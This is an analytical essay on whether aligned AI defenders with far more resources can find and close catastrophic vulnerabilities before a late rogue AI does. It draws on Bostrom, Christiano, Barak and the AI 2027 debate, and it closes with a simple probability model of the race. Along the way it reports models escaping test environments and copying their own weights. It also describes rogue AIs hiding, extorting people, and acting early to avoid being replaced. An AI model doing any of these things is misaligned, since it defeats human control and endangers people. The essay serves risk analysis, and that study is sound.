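# The race between a late rogue AI and better-resourced defenders to find catastrophic vulnerabilities

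## The scenario: a late rogue AI in a world that already has aligned AI

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want, and rogue if it pursues its own aims outside human control. The newsletter post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the classic picture of the danger, in which one rogue superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is enough to destroy humanity because nothing comparably capable opposes it.

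In this scenario, aligned AI came first. The aligned systems and the people and institutions using them hold most of the world's computing power and laboratories, and they have had time to prepare. Then an unaligned AI appears with few resources. It would probably lose an open contest. But if there is an undiscovered way to cause a global catastrophe, the unaligned AI may only need to find it before the defenders find it and deal with it.

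The aligned systems and their human operators are the incumbents, or defenders, and the unaligned AI is the latecomer. The incumbents may be several actors who aren't allied with each other. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post about almost the same contest, lists five forms a defensive AI could take, each with different legal limits on its actions: a private security company, a police force, an army, a secret service, or the government itself.

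The incumbents try to find and close every route to catastrophe, while the latecomer looks for one it can follow with its limited resources. The latecomer need not want destruction for its own sake. The same post describes a "blitz", in which an AI attacks infrastructure or extorts people to gain room to survive and gather resources. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord on why this might happen early, because a model that expects its owners to replace it within months cannot wait until it is sure of winning. An AI with that motive might stop at a threat, but the case to plan for is a latecomer willing to carry it out, since that is the hardest case for the defenders.

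### Where a latecomer could come from

The most straightforward route is that a company or state trains a capable system after the incumbents have theirs, with less care or less luck. Someone could also steal an existing model by copying its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and then retrain it to behave differently. Or a model could escape from a laboratory by itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both theft and escape among its open research questions: how to secure weights, and what security would work against a misaligned AI already inside the organisation.

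Some AI models have already escaped their test environment. In July 2026, several that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a separate laboratory test, which Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes, some models broke into a server and copied their own weights and supporting software onto it. Those models were following instructions, so the test is evidence of what they can do but not of whether they would try it on their own. An outside security expert thought this was probably the first time models had copied themselves this way, but did not find it very surprising.

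*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) maps what might happen after people deploy a highly advanced system. Only a small minority of its pathways keep the system under control for as long as it is in service. The map is conceptual and isn't based on measured frequencies, but the scenario requires only one failure, at any developer, at any time after the aligned systems are in place.

What a late rogue AI can do depends on which other AIs are running. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise in Washington in which AI researchers, former officials and others played through a crisis based on the forecast *AI 2027*. An AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players unplugged the world's servers. Locking everything down took them a few months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players agreed that it would find some way to expand its power. Their opinion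 is weak evidence about real systems. The post also points out a mistake that is more informative, which is that the players had switched off the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. In the scenario considered here, the incumbents keep their AIs running.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than special care.

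Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, since persuading colleagues to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. A ban on physics would have led the excluded physicists to guess at the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate the materials, but those were everywhere.

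Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, the world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Aligned AI might help with the first two, for instance through closer policing. The late rogue AI is relevant to the third, because it adds an actor willing to destroy civilisation even if every human is peaceful.

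The number of willing actors needed to cause a global catastrophe depends on the technology. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, each user could destroy a city, so a global catastrophe would take hundreds of people, though they would not need to coordinate. Bostrom also describes a biological agent that a semi-skilled team of five could produce in a year and that would kill billions from a single release. In that case one group would be enough, so reducing the number of willing people would not help unless it fell to zero.

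He supports this with a rough calculation. Nobody knows how many destructive actors a future black ball would require, so he suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely. If 100,000 people are willing to take part, a technology is fatal if it requires anywhere from one to 100,000 of them, a span of five powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people to 50,000 shrinks the span to 4.7, which cuts the risk by only 6 per cent (Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 per cent). If the same reasoning carries over to AI, making rogue systems rarer reduces the risk much less than one would hope. A late rogue AI also makes the two kinds of ball harder to distinguish, because software that copies itself can supply hundreds of actors if it finds computers to run on.

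Bostrom's urn model needs some changes before it can describe a race between defenders and a latecomer, and he suggests several himself. Originally, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He proposes giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others, and replacing the single hand with many prospectors. The model also needs a rule for what happens when the defenders draw a black ball first, because they can sometimes change the world so that the ball is no longer black.

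Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn holds any black balls, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it holds none. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but criticises how it is formulated. He argues that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that could ever exist. He also objects that it defines the default condition mostly by what is absent, using terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" that become unclear for beings very different from humans. This is a problem for the scenario here, because the actor is an AI. Nielsen calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, even under semi-anarchy. If that is true,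 a late rogue AI would almost certainly have no such capability to find.

One argument for a friendly world is that any easy route to disaster would have happened by accident already. Nielsen thinks this argument applies only to blind chance. Over billions of years, random motion has tried a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, but someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry, any of them could start one that spreads across the sand, taking its oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A long record without accidents is weak evidence of what a deliberate search would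 find, and both the rogue AI and the defenders are searching deliberately.

### What counts as a catastrophic vulnerability

A catastrophic vulnerability is a way, discovered or not, of causing a civilisation-scale disaster that existing defences would not stop. Following Bostrom, a disaster is civilisation-scale if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

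Counting a vulnerability "whether or not anyone has discovered it" departs from Bostrom's usage. In his easy-nukes story, the period of vulnerability begins when somebody finds the method. In a race, the two sides are looking for something that already exists, so it makes more sense to count it as a vulnerability even before anyone finds it.

Everyday weaknesses have the same form on a smaller scale. A bug in code that millions of computers share is present from the day the code ships, even if nobody finds it for ten years. A country that plants most of its fields with one variety of potato is vulnerable to any blight that variety cannot resist, including one that has not arrived yet. A power grid may run for decades even though losing one line on a hot afternoon would overload a second, and then a third.

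Each of these depends on the surrounding world as well as on the error, the blight or the broken line itself. Nielsen says he first thought of such dangers as a property of physical law and a civilisation's level of technology, but then changed his mind. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. Fire is a much smaller problem in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade. Defenders can therefore remove vulnerabilities without acting against the attacker, but they can also add some by accident when they build something new.

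### Discovering, exploiting and closing

Discussions of AI and catastrophe tend to conflate discovering a vulnerability, exploiting it and closing it. Discovering a vulnerability means learning that it exists and how it works. Exploiting it also takes materials, equipment, access and time. Closing it means changing the world so that no one can exploit it.

Nuclear weapons show that discovering a vulnerability, exploiting it and closing it can happen many years apart. Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Exploiting it took until 1945 and a project that cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, by Nielsen's figure. No one has yet closed the vulnerability. Treaties and controls have helped to keep the weapons in few hands, which makes exploitation harder, but no technology makes a nuclear explosion harmless, and Bostrom acknowledges that such a technology may be impossible.

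The latecomer has to find a vulnerability and then exploit it, which it may lack the resources to do. An idea that needs a large factory is of little use to an AI hiding on borrowed servers. Defenders have to close the vulnerabilities they find, and working out a fix isn't enough. After a software company writes a patch for a bug, some customers still haven't installed it. Closing a vulnerability can also be much harder than exploiting it. In the easy-nukes story, the instructions for making a bomb would fit on a page, but closing the vulnerability would mean ridding the world of glass, metal or batteries.

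Defenders who search for catastrophic vulnerabilities by experiment could set off the disaster they are trying to prevent, and whoever experiments most runs most of this risk. Bostrom cites the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

### What depends on the answer

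If the defenders reliably win this race, one safe early AI protects the world against later unsafe ones, and the world can survive an occasional failure at another developer. If they don't, making the first systems safe gives much less protection, and somebody has to prevent later unsafe AI from being built or stop it before it gets far in its search for vulnerabilities.

Leading developers already hope that aligned AI will defend against rogue AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wants aligned AI to secure infrastructure and counter rogue agents in real time, though he also warns against letting this become an excuse for recklessness. Such hopes rest on the strategy-stealing argument that aligned AI with more resources can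 copy whatever a rogue AI might do. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a decisive advantage for defence would make the world less reliant on pauses in AI development, which are hard to negotiate. But it concludes that the threat may persist even after researchers solve alignment, because defeat in one critical domain would undo success in all the others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite side and proposes a long halt. It argues that at least one new technology is overwhelmingly likely to be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against, whereas Bostrom leaves the matter open. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also expects well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences) to fail as defenders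 in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence and people would not trust them with enough power. The drastic remedies he considers include preventing the creation of all AGIs by force and relying on friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct.

Which side is right depends on several factors. K is the number of separate vulnerabilities that exist at the start, which may be zero. The head start is how long the defenders search before the latecomer begins, and the effort ratio, R, is their search effort divided by the latecomer's. Coverage is the share of vulnerabilities the defenders have found and closed, and overlap is the extent to which the two searches find the same ones. Computing power limits how fast the defenders and the latecomer can reason, and the need for physical experiments limits what they can find by reasoning alone. The closing delay is how long a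 vulnerability remains in the world after the defenders find it. General defences block whole classes of attack, including attacks nobody has thought of, so the defenders might not need a complete list of vulnerabilities.

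## The case for the incumbents and the case against it

The simplest reason to expect the incumbents to win is that they have more of everything. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asks what follows if unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. He would like to conclude that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources will then go, on average, to things that humans like. The argument has three premises:

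1. For any strategy by which an unaligned AI could gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much.
2. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
3. Groups that follow equally good strategies from equal positions can expect equal shares.

Premise 1 is the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it. If an unaligned AI makes money by some method, an aligned AI can use the same method to make money for humans. Christiano adds that the humans' influence must be flexible, meaning that they can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

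### The symmetry argument

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares, so that nobody has a built-in advantage. Taylor proves that in such a game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average if it knows the policies the other players follow.

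With k = 100, the majority divides into 99 groups, each the same size as the minority, and each group independently follows the minority's policy. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share. These shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so the minority gets at most 1 per cent and the majority gets the rest.

The majority can do this without keeping any secrets from the minority. Taylor points out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that all 99 groups had to keep secret would be fragile. Here the groups act independently, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has.

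In some games a majority can get far more than its proportional share. In Taylor's example, players choose from a very large number of actions, and only those who choose the most popular action get anything. A majority can take nearly everything by agreeing on a random action and playing it together, but only if it keeps the choice secret so that outsiders have to guess.

The proof assumes that the majority can copy the minority's policy, and Taylor acknowledges that this is harder in the real world. The best way for an agent to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has, so the majority would need to copy how the minority chooses a plan based on its circumstances. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai raised the related problem that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that the aligned AI can't observe or understand. Christiano replied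 that the aligned AI doesn't need to observe the strategy, because it can use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find it.

This reply is the part of the argument most useful for understanding the race to find vulnerabilities. If the defenders have 99 times the latecomer's computing power and equally good methods, they can run the latecomer's search first, but they still have to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

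### Strategies that destroy

Taylor's proof fails for a latecomer that is willing to cause a global catastrophe. The proof assumes a unit-sum game, in which the shares always add up to 1, but a catastrophe would leave much less to share. Copying the latecomer's strategy would only make things worse. Suppose the strategy has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each time someone tries it. If the AI and all 99 human groups each tried it once, the chance of surviving would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The defenders need a countermeasure instead, and being able to copy the strategy is no reason to think that one exists.

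Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He considers a failure to align AI the most important, but in this scenario the incumbents have already aligned their AI. Several of the other ten are directly relevant to a destructive latecomer.

An AI that cares only about making paperclips could exploit human fragility by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on, and humans couldn't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that the asymmetry might also go the other way, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. Bargaining poses another problem. If 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another, the minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority couldn't copy that threat. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is.

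Christiano also considers recklessness, where agents who don't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. He doubts that this adds much to the danger, since extinction seems far easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he thinks the difference is too small to make accidents the larger danger. This offers little reassurance about a late rogue AI, which may be trying to cause extinction. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's list had no separate entry for agents whose goal is to kill everyone, and that some humans have this goal, for instance because they want to eliminate suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

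The last item on the list is that humans want many things besides influence over the long-term future. Suppose humans have 99 units of resources and the AI has 1. If humans devote only a tenth of theirs to gaining that influence while the AI devotes everything, they put in 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and the AI can expect about 9 per cent of the influence (Christiano rounds this to 10) instead of 1 per cent. The same applies to a search for vulnerabilities. If incumbents have 99 times the latecomer's resources but put a tenth of them into the search, while the latecomer puts in everything, the effort ratio, R, is only about 10.

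Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to use as a default. He also says a large majority can do better than copying the minority by stopping it from doing something bad. In a comment, the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep what they had. He found it hard to see how the world would get into that position, but he thought it could happen in the late rogue AI scenario, where people mostly solve alignment and somebody then creates an unaligned AI by accident or on purpose.

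### A latecomer that hides

The incumbents can only stop a latecomer if they know about it. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries about a world with many AIs that follow human orders and can improve themselves. In his scenario, someone eventually tells one of them to hide, become more intelligent and take over. The AI builds self-copying factories, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and develops new weapons until one works. Better network security doesn't help much, because the AI does most of its work elsewhere. Herd expects whoever attacks first to win, since it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise.

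A commenter objected that if attacking first is decisive, the incumbents could use the same capabilities to stop anyone from building a rival AI. If even that is too hard, a latecomer that won couldn't keep its position either. Herd answered that the incumbents might have the ability but not use it, because more ethical people are slower to risk mass destruction. The objection is strong against a latecomer that wants to rule the world, but weaker against one that would settle for wrecking it, since that doesn't require controlling anything afterwards.

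Herd also summarises Eli Tyre's proposed conditions under which such conflicts become so dangerous that somebody has to prevent them. The decisive technology must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and it must be possible to develop and use cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this plausible because of adverse selection. Attackers choose how to attack, so the average balance between attack and defence matters less than the balance in the area where attack is easiest. But a technology that favours the more intelligent side would probably help the incumbents, so a latecomer with few resources needs one that favours attack even when the attacker is weaker.

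The law also restricts the defenders more than the rogue AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI police force could act only after a suspect had broken a law, and only within its own territory. A rogue AI can take over servers and pay people with stolen money. The defenders have other advantages, including public credibility, the cooperation of the authorities, and lawful access to money, staff and communication channels. These advantages are most useful once the defenders know whom they are looking for.

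### Finding the danger first

If the latecomer might stay hidden, the defenders have to find the vulnerabilities before it does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a reason to expect that they will. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Christiano argued that by the time AI can defeat humanity decisively with something like nanotechnology, earlier AI systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research and development. He therefore thought it was a mistake to imagine an AI with such advanced technology attacking a world that has only today's defences.

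The argument assumes that less capable systems come first, that people use them for research, and that the decisive technology is difficult enough to arrive only after this research has produced results. The first two assumptions are even safer here than in the case Christiano had in mind, because the incumbents' systems are aligned and there are far more of them. The third is the weakest, because the decisive technology could be easy to develop. A 1930s physicist could have made the "easy nukes" Bostrom imagines.

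Better research can also help the latecomer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is that it confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not an AI gets out of control. If the incumbents publish their discoveries or sell the resulting equipment widely, a latecomer can use them without repeating the research.

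Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, makes the fullest case for the incumbents in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else. His example is North Korea, which is believed to have more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With that arsenal it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated country.

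Barak then treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people and AIs can use for attack, for defence, or for neutral purposes such as making a profit. Today the resources spent on defence and policing far exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. More intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more, so a large enough lead in defensive intelligence should keep the present balance. The lead would also let aligned AIs discover dangerous technologies, such as a cheaper way of enriching uranium, first and give people time to prepare. Barak therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He adds that Bostrom assumed governments had little capacity for prevention, but that they have since imposed harsh measures quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

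North Korea's restraint is weak evidence of what a state with 50 bombs could do if it didn't mind being destroyed, because its leaders want to survive and other countries can deter them by threatening retaliation. A late rogue AI that expects its owners or the authorities to delete it might not mind being destroyed.

Barak also argues that the difficulty of an attack rises faster than the damage it does, so killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. In the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he guessed that killing 99 per cent of people would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it was more like twice as hard. Greenblatt also noted that an attacker might not need to kill everyone. If an AI with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources destroyed 99.95 per cent of its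 adversaries, it would be about twice as strong as whoever was left. The rising difficulty mostly protects against extinction, and less against a disaster that kills 15 per cent of people, which is enough to count as civilisation-scale.

### Many threats, each of which may favour attack

One of Barak's critics, commenting on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, answered that several technologies could each end the world. The commenter listed nuclear weapons, biological weapons, mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of life's usual molecules), nanobots and vacuum decay (a speculative collapse of space). To be confident of survival, one must believe that aligned AIs can defend against all of them and will have enough time to do so. The world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with several close calls, and the commenter doubted that it would survive many more such technologies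 within a few years.

Barak thought this amounted to claiming that attack has an infinite advantage. The commenter denied it and gave the example of an asteroid approaching Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have taken finite intelligence and resources, but far more than people had at the time. The only defence against vacuum decay may be to stop anyone from triggering it.

In an exchange with Barak, Greenblatt suggested that about 50 biologists with substantial funding and ten years could create mirror bacteria if nobody stopped them, and that most people would probably die. Barak replied that 5,000 biologists trying to foresee and prepare for whatever those 50 might do would have a good chance. That is an effort ratio of 100 in the terms used here. Greenblatt thought 5,000 might not be enough to keep deaths below 30 per cent, partly because medicine for humans wouldn't save the plants they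 depend on. Another participant expected that mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and could ultimately be countered.

Both sides were making informed guesses. Barak said he wasn't a biologist and wasn't sure that intelligence was what limited attackers or defenders. Greenblatt conceded that US intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop this particular project, and that humanity could win a war against a rogue AI. He also expected defence to do about as well as attack at the highest levels of technology, although people might have to live inside sealed laboratories. He worried about an intermediate period in which attack could have an advantage of much more than 100 to 1.

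The disagreement is more precise than whether the world is vulnerable. Barak's case requires attack's advantage to be smaller than R, not merely finite, for every threat the latecomer could carry out. However many dangerous technologies the critics list, at least one must favour attack by more than R and be within the means of an actor with few resources.

Barak's example of pandemic lockdowns has a similar problem. One commenter argued that the measures worked only because COVID-19 wasn't deadlier, and that responding to it cost far more than creating such a pandemic would. A defence that expensive can succeed against one threat, but the defenders may face several at once.

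Part of the disagreement is about what defenders need to be able to do. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that a defensive AI must be able to do all the damage the attacker could, starting with the same resources. Incumbents with most of the world's laboratories could probably meet this standard, but they might still be unable to protect anyone. The standard may also be too strict in some cases, since a programmer who proves that software has no bugs of a certain kind doesn't need to know how to exploit them.

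### The exchange over AI 2027

In July 2025, several of these arguments came up in a dispute about *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of much of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote a critique, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

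Buterin objects that the forecast gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. He estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people quickly to isolate would cut it by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Buterin says the combined reduction, a factor of 18, would stop even measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, from spreading.

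He is similarly optimistic about software. A bug-finding AI would help attackers if they alone had it at first, but once everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before releasing the code. His figures are rough, and he makes the plan depend on conditions that could fail: Consensus-1 must not control local security forces, disable everyone's defences by hacking, or persuade people that they don't need any.

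Kokotajlo agrees that a rival aligned AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he fears that an AI six months ahead would think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. The researcher Tom Davidson is less worried about a six-month lag, because he thinks an AI takeover and the physical infrastructure for it would take years.

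Abram Demski, another researcher, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that humans can list in advance. He also points out that all the best AIs in the forecast belong to one misaligned coalition, so the AIs meant to produce the defences could simply fail to do so. Yudkowsky doubts that people would build defences in time anyway. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even after COVID-19, governments neither shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous nor invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

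### When the rogue AI is late

In *AI 2027*, the rogue AI is ahead of everyone, and both its developer and the US government trust it. A latecomer has none of these advantages, which makes almost every argument in the debate stronger or weaker.

Buterin's main point becomes stronger because the incumbents have the strongest AI and don't have to rely on the second-strongest to install defences. But his deterrence argument becomes weaker because it depends on the attacker already holding a powerful position, which a latecomer doesn't. He suggests that even an imperfect defence would discourage an AI in such a position, because an attack that partly failed would put that position at risk.

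If the incumbents' own systems are aligned, there is little danger of sabotage from within, and Demski's point about a misaligned coalition no longer applies. His other point is also much weaker, because the defenders have their own AIs that can list possible attacks, and those AIs start out at least as capable as the latecomer.

Kokotajlo feared that a rogue AI, being more capable than the defenders, would find a strategy they had missed. A less capable AI could still do so by looking somewhere else or getting lucky, but if the defenders put far more effort into searching, this should happen much less often for any given vulnerability. How much less often depends on how similar the two searches are.

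Davidson's argument now supports both sides. If a catastrophe requires robot factories or a large military, the latecomer needs years to build them, and the incumbents have time to notice. But the defenders' filters, sensors and repaired software also take years to install. If an attack requires only a small laboratory or a network connection, a six-month lead in knowledge may not be enough, because the defenders could know about a vulnerability but not have fixed it by the time the latecomer finds it.

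Yudkowsky's objection still holds, because it concerns whether people prepare, not which AI is ahead. Barak himself gives an example. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used cryptographic function, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Such delays happened without aligned AIs, which could do much of the work cheaply and should make preparation faster. But somebody would still have to pay for the new equipment and agree to install it.

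### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Once the rogue AI is late and poor, the two sides agree on more than they seem to. Barak accepts that an unaligned superintelligence could do massive harm, and Greenblatt accepts that defenders could win. Their remaining disagreements turn on questions that have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet:

- Is there any catastrophic vulnerability for which defence costs more than R times as much as attack? Barak and Greenblatt disagree about whether one exists at R = 100.
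- Could an actor with few resources exploit it without anyone noticing? If it takes 50 experts, ten years and substantial funding, the defenders have many chances to intervene.
- How often does a small search find something that a much larger one has missed? Christiano's reply to Wei Dai works best if the answer is almost never.
- What share of their resources do the incumbents actually spend on looking for vulnerabilities and closing them? At a tenth, a lead of 99 to 1 shrinks to about 10 to 1.
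- Can the defenders install a countermeasure faster than the latecomer can turn the same discovery into an attack?
- Will governments and companies pay for defences against a disaster that hasn't happened yet?

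## One success against complete coverage: a simple model of the race

People in computer security often say that an attacker has to find only one flaw, while the defenders have to find and fix them all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI and hacking, but adds that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which gives the defenders a chance to notice it, and that the overall balance is unclear. The incumbents' lead in resources would hardly matter if this asymmetry alone decided the race, and an AI with 1 per cent of the resources would be a minor problem if resources alone decided it. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two combine. It is not a published estimate of the risk.

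### The model

Suppose that K catastrophic vulnerabilities exist and nobody has found any of them. The defenders and the latecomer start searching at the same moment, and both search at random. Each side has a small hourly chance of finding any particular vulnerability it hasn't found yet. That chance is the same for every vulnerability and in every hour, and finding one vulnerability doesn't help a side find the others. The defenders search R times as fast, so their hourly chance is R times the latecomer's. When the defenders find a vulnerability, they close it at once. When the latecomer finds one that is still open, it causes a catastrophe.

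With a single vulnerability, the race is like a lottery in which the latecomer holds one ticket and the defenders hold R. Whenever the first discovery happens, the probability that the latecomer made it is 1/(R + 1). If R is 99, the latecomer wins one time in 100.

The time each side needs to find a vulnerability follows an exponential distribution, with rate λ for the latecomer and Rλ for the defenders. The chance that the latecomer is first is λ/(λ + Rλ), which simplifies to 1/(1 + R). Because λ cancels, the result is the same for obscure and obvious vulnerabilities, as long as each is equally hard for both sides to find.

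The defenders have to win this lottery K times in a row. Since the K races are independent, the chance that they do is R/(R + 1) multiplied by itself K times. The latecomer gets at least one vulnerability with probability

1 − (R/(R + 1))^K

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race close to the K = 1 case, in which an attacker and a defender try to discover one software vulnerability and both discovery times are exponential. That model also has a repair rate, which determines how long a break-in lasts if the attacker wins, so a company can make up for slow discovery with fast repair. Much less can be repaired after a civilisation-scale disaster, so in the model here the defenders' first loss ends the race.

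### Comparing R with K

The table gives the latecomer's chance of being first to at least one vulnerability.

| Effort ratio (R) | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

When there is only one vulnerability, the latecomer's chance of success equals its share of the total search effort. This matches Christiano's hope that an AI with 1 per cent of the resources would get about 1 per cent of the influence. But with R still at 99, the latecomer's chance rises to about 10 per cent for 10 vulnerabilities and 63 per cent for 100.

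Dividing K by R + 1 gives the expected number of vulnerabilities that the latecomer reaches first. If this number is well below 1, it is roughly the probability of a catastrophe. If it is 1, the probability is about 63 per cent. Keeping the risk down to 1 per cent takes an R about 100 times as large as K, so with 100 vulnerabilities the defenders need to search about 9,950 times as fast as the latecomer.

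A lead of 99 to 1 has to be large compared with K, not just with an even contest. If each of the five technologies that Barak's critic listed contained one separate vulnerability, a latecomer facing R = 99 would have about a 5 per cent chance of success. Barak could call those good odds for the defenders while the critic, accepting the same numbers, called the risk unacceptable.

If the incumbents put only a tenth of their resources into the search, R falls from 99 to about 10, and the risk with 10 vulnerabilities rises from 10 per cent to 62 per cent.

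Nobody knows K, and it may be zero. Suppose someone thinks that 0, 1, 10 and 100 are equally likely. With R at 99, the overall risk is the average of 0, 1, 10 and 63 per cent, or about 18 per cent, and most of this comes from the possibility that K is 100. Evidence against a large K would therefore reassure them far more than evidence that K is 0 rather than 1.

K can also grow, because new technology can create new vulnerabilities. If one appears every year and R is 99, the latecomer has a 1 per cent chance of reaching each one first. Over 50 years, it has about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one first, even if the defenders had already closed every vulnerability that existed at the start.

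### The level of effort

The formula contains the ratio between the two sides' efforts but not their absolute size. If both sides double their effort, the race goes twice as fast and the latecomer's chance stays the same.

This seems to conflict with a well-known argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises. When both sides invest little, the defender probably hasn't found the vulnerability that the attacker has, so more investment by both helps the attacker. When both invest a great deal, the defender can plausibly find every vulnerability, so further investment by both helps the defender.

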